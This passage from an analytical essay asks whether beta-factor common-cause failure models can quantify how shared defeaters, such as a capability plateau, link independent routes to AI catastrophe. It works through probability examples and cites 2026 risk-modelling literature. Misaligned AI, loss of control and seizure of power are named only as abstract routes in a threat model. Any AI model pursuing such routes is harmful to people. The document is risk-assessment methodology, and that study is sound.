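Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, suspects that this happens. In a survey of climate experts he discusses, those who expected severe damage from climate change and had little confidence in efforts to prevent it were more opposed to geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. This surprised him, because people who expect other measures to fail might be thought more likely to want an alternative. He guesses that the experts had a general sense of how bad the future would be and drew on it for every answer, instead of considering each question separately.

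He proposes a test using questions that all bear on climate disaster but have no obvious connection with one another, such as how much the Asian monsoon would weaken with 1°C of warming and how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040. If the answers to all of them were correlated, that would be evidence of a general factor of doom.

Heninger suggests that AI safety researchers may have the same habit. He lists nine questions, including when AGI will arrive, how hard it is to teach values to an AI, and how hard it is to enforce good governance. The answers to some pairs of questions should be correlated, but people disagree about which pairs and even about the direction. He would therefore be surprised if beliefs about all nine were correlated for good reasons.

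He says he has no good evidence that they do, only a vague impression. When he checked a few random pairs of questions in a survey of machine learning researchers, the answers didn't look correlated. Those respondents weren't AI safety researchers, and he wasn't sure whether they had detailed models of the future or no model at all. The general factor of doom is therefore a hypothesis, but anyone inferring dependence from a survey has to rule it out.

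An invented survey shows how misleading the inference could be. Half the forecasters give each of five routes a 10% chance of being open, and the other half give each 30%. All of them consider the routes independent. Estimates for any two routes are perfectly correlated across forecasters, because each forecaster gives every route the same probability. A researcher who mistook this correlation for full dependence between the routes would put the probability of catastrophe at 20%, the average estimate for a single route. The forecasters' own assumptions imply 41% for the first half and 83% for the second, an average of 62%.

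That average is still five points below the 67% for five independent routes that are each open 20% of the time. The difference comes from not knowing which group is right. This uncertainty is a real source of dependence if the groups disagree about something that affects every route, such as the competence of governments, but not if they differ only in temperament.

Conditional questions can help to separate pessimism from belief in a link between the routes, provided each forecaster answers both versions: how likely the second route is to be open if the first is open, and how likely if the first is blocked. If the two routes have the same marginal probability, the difference between the answers equals the correlation, so answers of 40% and 15% imply a correlation of 0.25. Someone who answers 30% to both is more pessimistic than someone who answers 10% to both, but neither sees any link between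 the routes.

The subtraction removes general pessimism only if pessimism raises both answers by the same amount. A pessimistic forecaster might treat one open route as confirmation that everything will go wrong, which would widen the gap between the answers. Asking the same forecasters paired questions about unrelated subjects, as in Heninger's test, would show whether they also see links where there is no reason to expect any.

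## Can the models measure how one defeater links AI routes?

Because routes resemble redundant components, it may seem that the beta-factor formula, given q and β for the routes, should measure how strongly a defeater links them. The argument has four premises:

- Routes can be listed as distinct components.
- The blocking of a route has a probability that evidence can inform.
- A ratio between shared and separate failures, learned elsewhere, also holds for routes.
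- A defeater blocks every route for the whole period considered, and does not merely delay some of them.

If all four are true, the exact formula gives the right answer.

### Listing the routes

Drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that analysts in nuclear power and aerospace can specify the ways a system may fail and set bounds on them. They argue that this isn't true of the most advanced AI systems, which have general abilities and work in open-ended environments. They also note that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, has many overlapping entries.

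Overlap between listed routes can matter about as much as a fairly strong defeater. Suppose someone lists five independent routes, each blocked with a probability of 0.75, and calculates a 76% probability of catastrophe. If two of the entries describe the same events, there are only four routes and the correct figure is 68%. A full defeater with a probability of 0.1 would lower the total for five distinct routes by almost the same amount, to 69%.

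Overlap is also hard to avoid. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment. But if a company racing a rival skips a safety test and releases a misaligned system, the resulting catastrophe belongs in three of these categories. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that the categories interact and warn that blocking one pathway doesn't settle the overall risk until someone has examined the alternative routes and the weaknesses they share.

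The best reply is that a fault tree needs clear definitions, but the boundaries they draw don't have to be natural ones. Nuclear analysts, for example, decide by convention where a generator ends and its fuel supply begins. For AI, an analyst could define each route by the final step that does the damage, such as a pathogen release or a seizure of power, and treat corporate racing as a cause that makes several routes more likely.

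The definitions must still allow two routes to be open at once. If a catastrophe counts only under the route that causes it first, no two routes can both count. The total probability is then the sum of the routes' probabilities, and β is not used in the calculation.

With careful definitions, a short list of broad routes can serve as a set of components, though it will probably still omit some routes. If the full defeater has a probability of 0.1, and each route is blocked with a probability of 0.75 when there is no defeater, adding a sixth route to the five raises the total probability of catastrophe from 69% to 74%. The total cannot exceed 90%, however many routes the list omits, provided the defeater would block those routes too.

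### Evidence about blocking

Troffaes and colleagues observe that, for ordinary equipment, analysts generally know a lot about one of the models' inputs, a component's total failure rate, and very little about the other, the alpha factors. For AI routes, analysts have no failure rate to start from either.

But analysts can estimate a probability without such a count. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that adapts probabilistic risk assessment to AI. Assessors trace how a system's characteristics could lead to harm, assign a risk band instead of a single probability, and record their assumptions. Jackson and colleagues add that analysts can update such estimates with capability tests, reports of real incidents, and exercises in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses.

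Evidence about one step of a route can also limit the probability that the whole route is open. Suppose a pathogen release requires useful help from an AI system, access to materials and a failure of containment. If there is good evidence that a group would get the materials at most 40% of the time, the route is open at most 40% of the time, so q is at least 0.6. Evidence that a step is easy is less informative. If AI systems would give useful help 95% of the time, the probability that the route is open could still be anywhere from zero to 95%. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise say that support for one step doesn't automatically extend to the entire pathway.

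So evidence can inform q, at least roughly, but the argument also requires a measure of the link between routes, which q doesn't provide. Even if we knew for certain that each of five associated routes was blocked 75% of the time, the probability of catastrophe could be anywhere between 25% and 76%.

### Transferring the ratio

An analyst has to use the ratio to narrow that range. According to O'Connor and Mosleh, the beta-factor, multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor models rest on the hypothesis that an average ratio from many systems can be combined with the failure rate of one particular system. They list these limitations: the models assume that the ratio is transferable, assume that every failure cause can spread through the group, and cannot account for an unusual system design.

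Their worked example, which uses invented data, shows how much the design matters. Three pumps do the same job. Pumps 1 and 2 share a maintenance team and a room, while pumps 1 and 3 share only an installation procedure. If a pair shared all these coupling factors, its α₂ would be 0.04. Counting only the factors each pair shares gives 0.039 for pumps 1 and 2 and 0.001 for pumps 1 and 3. The average ratio is nearly right for pumps 1 and 2 but about 38 times too high for pumps 1 and 3, even though all three pumps are in the same plant.

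A similar problem arises with real equipment. NRC staff use a provisional multiplier of 0.1 across reactors. For one plant's four diesel generators, it lowers the probability of a shared failure of all four from about 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 220,000. The staff suggest 0.2 or more for battery chargers and some strainer failures, so the appropriate multiplier varies with the type of equipment even when engineers have decades of records.

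A fixed β also makes the probability of a shared defeater rise with the total probability that a route is blocked, which makes little sense for AI routes. Suppose β is 0.5 and each route's probability of being blocked, q, is 0.8, so a full defeater has a probability of 0.4. Governments then improve the separate protections against each route, and q rises to 0.9. If β stays at 0.5, the defeater's probability rises to 0.45, even though nobody has learned anything about whether alignment is easy or AI will plateau. A fixed ratio is easier to defend for pumps, because better maintenance may well reduce both a pump's own faults and the shared ones.

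Replacing pumps with a closer source, such as earlier disasters that people feared would come by many routes, may not save the premise. During the Cold War, for example, a nuclear war could have started through a false alarm, a border clash or an unauthorised launch. We can't infer β from the absence of a war, because deterrence may have blocked every route at once, which would give a β near 1, or people may have defused each crisis for reasons peculiar to it, which would give a β near zero.

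This premise fails for every ratio now available, so an analyst can choose a β for AI routes but can't estimate it from pump failure data.

### Named causes belong in the fault tree

Even for pumps, engineers don't use β to measure the effect of a cause they can name. Like the NRC's 1988 procedures, NUREG/CR-5485 puts known dependencies in the fault tree and uses parametric models only for the rest. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for Conducting Common Cause Failure Analysis in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (1992) makes the same division.

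The rule affects the failure records too. Wishart and colleagues explain that a component may stop because a supporting one has failed, as when a broken air line disables a valve. The American database does not count such failures as common-cause events if a plant's risk model would reasonably be expected to include the dependence. Values of β based on those records therefore leave out many of the strongest known links between components. Someone who uses one to represent all the defeaters of AI routes is treating the dependence that remains as if it were the total.

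For AI, β or an equivalent allowance would therefore cover only the unnamed defeaters. Suppose a plateau has a probability of 0.1, unnamed full defeaters together have a probability of u, and the two are independent. If neither holds, each of five routes is blocked with a probability of 0.75. The probability of catastrophe is then

(1 − 0.1) × (1 − u) × (1 − 0.75⁵)

which is 69% if u is zero, 67% if it is 0.03 and 62% if it is 0.1. A parametric model could help only with u, the number for which there is the least evidence.

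The explicit version also shows what to change when new information arrives. If u is 0.03 and we learn that there will be no plateau, we remove the first factor and the total rises from 67% to 74%. The beta-factor version combines the same two defeaters into a single β of 16%, and someone who had only that figure couldn't tell how much of it to remove.

Troffaes and colleagues accept this ordering. Their model allows arbitrary probabilities for joint failures because it doesn't describe each way a shared cause could operate. They say an analyst with the information could write such a description, which might make the parametric model obsolete and allow more detailed inferences.

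### β as a summary

A defender of the models can accept all this and still find a use for β. After giving every defeater its own probability, an analyst can use β to summarise how much of the blocking is shared. β also allows a sensitivity test, in which the analyst varies an uncertain input to see how much the result changes. NRC staff recommend such tests for their own provisional multiplier.

The test can be informative even if nobody knows β. For the five routes, the probability of catastrophe stays above 50% unless β exceeds about 0.41, so anyone who accepts the other numbers and claims only that catastrophe is more likely than not can ignore disputes about whether β is 0.1 or 0.3. A β of 0.41 is hard to assess directly, but it means that a full defeater has a probability of 34%. People can assess that by asking whether a plateau, easy alignment and everything else that might block all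 five routes add up to 34%.

A summary is also less useful once someone learns why a route is blocked. Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026), in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications*, discuss what an analyst should do when a plant finds one of several similar pumps out of service. They describe three treatments, and they want software to let the analyst choose between them:

- **No CCF:** the fault affects only that pump, so the probabilities of shared failures stay as they were.
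- **Conditional CCF:** a shared cause may be responsible, so the analyst recalculates those probabilities given that one pump has failed.
- **Full CCF:** the analyst treats every shared failure that includes the pump as having happened.

Suppose the only full defeater is a plateau, which has a probability of 0.1, and we learn that one of the five routes is blocked. The table gives the probability that at least one of the other four is open.

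| What we know about the blocked route | Treatment | Probability of a plateau | Catastrophe by another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better biosecurity blocked it | No CCF | 10% | 62% |
| Something blocked it, cause unknown | Conditional CCF | 13% | 60% |
| A plateau blocked it | Full CCF | 100% | 0% |

β corresponds to the 13% in the second row. It has no bearing on the other two, where the cause is known, and those are the cases in which an argument about a particular defeater takes place.

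### A defeater that leaks

The formula with a single c also assumes that the defeater never fails. Suppose again that a defeater has a probability of 0.1, and that without it each of five routes is blocked with a probability of 0.75. If it blocks all the routes with certainty, the probability that all five are blocked is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.314

and the probability of catastrophe is 69%. Now suppose the defeater leaks, so that when it holds, each route is blocked with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that all five are blocked becomes

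0.1 × 0.9⁵ + 0.9 × 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.273

and the probability of catastrophe is 73%. Each route in the leaky case is blocked 76.5% of the time overall. Five independent routes with that same marginal probability give 74%, so the leaky defeater has reduced the total by only about one percentage point through the dependence it creates. For the full defeater, the equivalent reduction is more than three points.

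Adding routes widens the gap.

| Number of routes | Full defeater | Leaky defeater | Independent routes, each blocked 76.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69% | 73% | 74% |
| 10 | 85% | 91% | 93% |
| 20 | 89.7% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 90.0% | 99.95% | over 99.99% |

The full defeater keeps the total probability below 90%. The leaky defeater sets no such limit, because its chance of stopping all n routes is 0.9ⁿ, which falls from 59% for five routes to 12% for twenty and 0.5% for fifty.

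How much this matters depends on the size of the leak. If the defeater blocks each route 99% of the time, the probability that at least one of five routes leads to catastrophe is 69%, the same to the nearest percentage point as with no leak. With twenty routes it is 91.5%, slightly above the ceiling, and with a hundred it is 96%. For five or ten routes, a defeater that almost never fails can be treated as a full one.

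Experts would struggle to tell the full defeater from the leaky one, which blocks 90% of the time. If they learned that one route was open, they should put the probability that a second was open at 25.0% in the full case and 24.4% in the leaky case. Nobody can reliably distinguish probabilities that close together, but with fifty routes, the probability that at least one is open is 90% in the full case and 99.95% in the leaky case. Experts are more likely to find a leak by asking how the defeater works and whether any route could survive it.

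### Delay as a kind of leak

The premise that a defeater lasts for the whole period is weakest for a stall in AI progress. Take a period of 30 years, and suppose that without a stall each route has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe in that time, spread evenly over the years. (Here "evenly" means that the chance in any one year, if no catastrophe has yet come by that route, stays the same.) A stall that begins at once and lasts 20 years leaves 10 years of exposure. The probability that the route causes no catastrophe in those 10 years is

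0.75^(10/30) ≈ 0.91

A 20-year stall therefore acts almost exactly like the leaky defeater above. It prevents any catastrophe while it lasts, but over 30 years it blocks each route only about 91% of the time. Over 60 years, it would block each route even less often.

The delay might reduce risk by more than this. Sienicki and Sienicki define the capability–control gap as the difference between AI's capabilities and society's capacity to monitor, constrain and interrupt AI. If capabilities stall while controls keep improving, the gap narrows. If that halved the yearly risk after the stall, each route would be blocked about 95% of the time instead of 91%. The delay could also reduce risk by less, if cheaper computing accumulated during the stall and made progress unusually fast when it resumed. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that there is no agreed measure of either capabilities or control,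 so we can't use the gap to find the missing number.

The premise would hold over a shorter period. If the question covers only the next 20 years, a 20-year stall that starts now blocks every route that needs further progress. But the answer then applies only to those 20 years, so it cannot be compared with a claim like Soares's, which concerns ruin within our lifetimes.

Delay may also affect routes unequally. A temporary ban on training larger models might postpone loss of control while it lasted but do nothing to stop someone using an existing model to help make a pathogen, in which case it wouldn't be a defeater for that route.

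### How much the defeater's probability matters

The next table varies the probability of the defeater from 2% to 50%. In every row, each route is blocked with a probability of 0.75 when the defeater is absent, so the marginal probabilities change from row to row. The leaky defeater again blocks each route with a probability of 0.9.

| Probability of the defeater | β, if it is full | Full, 5 routes | Leaky, 5 routes | Full, 20 routes | Leaky, 20 routes |
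|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 75% | 76% | 98% | 99% |
| 5% | 7% | 72% | 75% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 13% | 69% | 73% | 90% | 98% |
| 20% | 25% | 61% | 69% | 80% | 97% |
| 50% | 57% | 38% | 59% | 50% | 94% |

With five routes, the probability of a full defeater affects the result more than anything else in the table. Raising it from 2% to 50% cuts the probability of catastrophe roughly in half. With twenty routes, whether the defeater leaks matters more. When the defeater has a 50% probability, the probability of catastrophe is 94% if it leaks and 50% if it doesn't.

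The hardware range for β, 1 to 10%, covers only the first two rows for a full defeater. Deciding whether a particular defeater belongs in those rows requires evidence about AI.

### Evidence on a capability plateau

A lasting capability plateau is a good test, because people measure AI capabilities continually. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many AI tests into a single Capabilities Index. In September 2026, it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. This is strong evidence that no plateau had begun by then, at least in the abilities the index covers.

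Two years of steady growth are much weaker evidence about a plateau that might begin later. Suppose that in September 2024 someone gave a 10% chance that a plateau would begin within 20 years, spread evenly over that time. The two years of growth rule out a tenth of those cases, so the probability falls to 9.1%. For the five routes with a full defeater, the probability of catastrophe then rises from 68.6% to 69.3%.

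The same trend should have moved some people further. If someone had assigned half of that 10% to a plateau starting within the first two years, their probability of a plateau would now be 5.3%, and the total would be 72%. How far the evidence moves an estimate depends on when the person expected the plateau to start, which a probability without a date doesn't specify.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, treats a slowdown or plateau, continued progress at recent rates, and a sharp acceleration as all plausible by 2030. That makes it hard to defend a probability very close to zero or one for a plateau by then, but both 5% and 20% are consistent with it. Because the report's projections stop at 2030, they don't show whether a plateau would last. The reader of Soares's post who gave a decades-long stall less than 5% was estimating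 something narrower than a slowdown before 2030, so the two views are compatible.

Neither source shows how many routes a plateau would block. An index of general capability does not identify the level at which a pathogen release or a seizure of power becomes possible. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that AI need not surpass people in every field to create serious problems of control, and that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. If so, AI might already be capable enough for some routes by the time progress plateaus.

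Suppose a plateau has a probability of 0.1 and blocks four of the five routes, while the fifth is unaffected but still blocked 75% of the time for its own reasons. The probability of catastrophe is then 71%, compared with 69% if the plateau blocks all five. If the plateau has a probability of 0.5, the figures are 51% and 38%. Which routes escape the plateau therefore matters more when the plateau is more probable. Identifying those routes requires separate evidence about the abilities each one demands. For example, researchers could test whether present systems already give enough help with the hardest steps of making a pathogen, which another year of data on the capability trend would not show.

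### Earlier models of AI catastrophe

Nobody appears to have published a beta-factor, multiple Greek letter or alpha-factor model of routes to AI catastrophe. The closest use of β is in Ghanem and Al-Bander's model of AI auditors, where every component is a safeguard rather than a route.

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) sets out the ways in which AI far more capable than people could cause a catastrophe, and joins them with logic gates. With one choice of gate, for example, the AI would have safe goals only if four safety measures were all in place before its abilities took off. The paper argues that analysing these pathways is not fundamentally different from analysing the pathways to other technological disasters. This supports treating routes as parts of a fault tree, but it doesn't show that the tree would supply the ratios.

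Sienicki and Sienicki call their method failure-mode analysis, but they deliberately avoid scoring how often each failure would occur or estimating a probability of extinction.

Jackson and colleagues compare two proposals for quantifying AI risk. One estimates the risk of particular scenarios. The other sets limits on acceptable risk using Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each event's probability depends on the events leading into it. Such a network can represent, for instance, a cyberattack whose later stages succeed only if the earlier ones do. Jackson and colleagues see this as an advantage over simpler models that treat such factors as independent or only weakly correlated. But they say that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to give well-calibrated estimates for them. Their paper concentrates on AI-enabled cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear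 threats and some forms of loss of control, and doesn't propose a complete model for any of them.

A network for five routes and one plateau would need only eleven numbers: the probability of the plateau, and each route's chance of being blocked with and without it. If all five chances with the plateau were 1, the plateau would be a full defeater. If they were all 0.9, it would be the leaky defeater. A route would escape the plateau if its chance of being blocked were no higher with the plateau than without it. The analyst has to estimate the five chances with the plateau route by route and can't use β instead.
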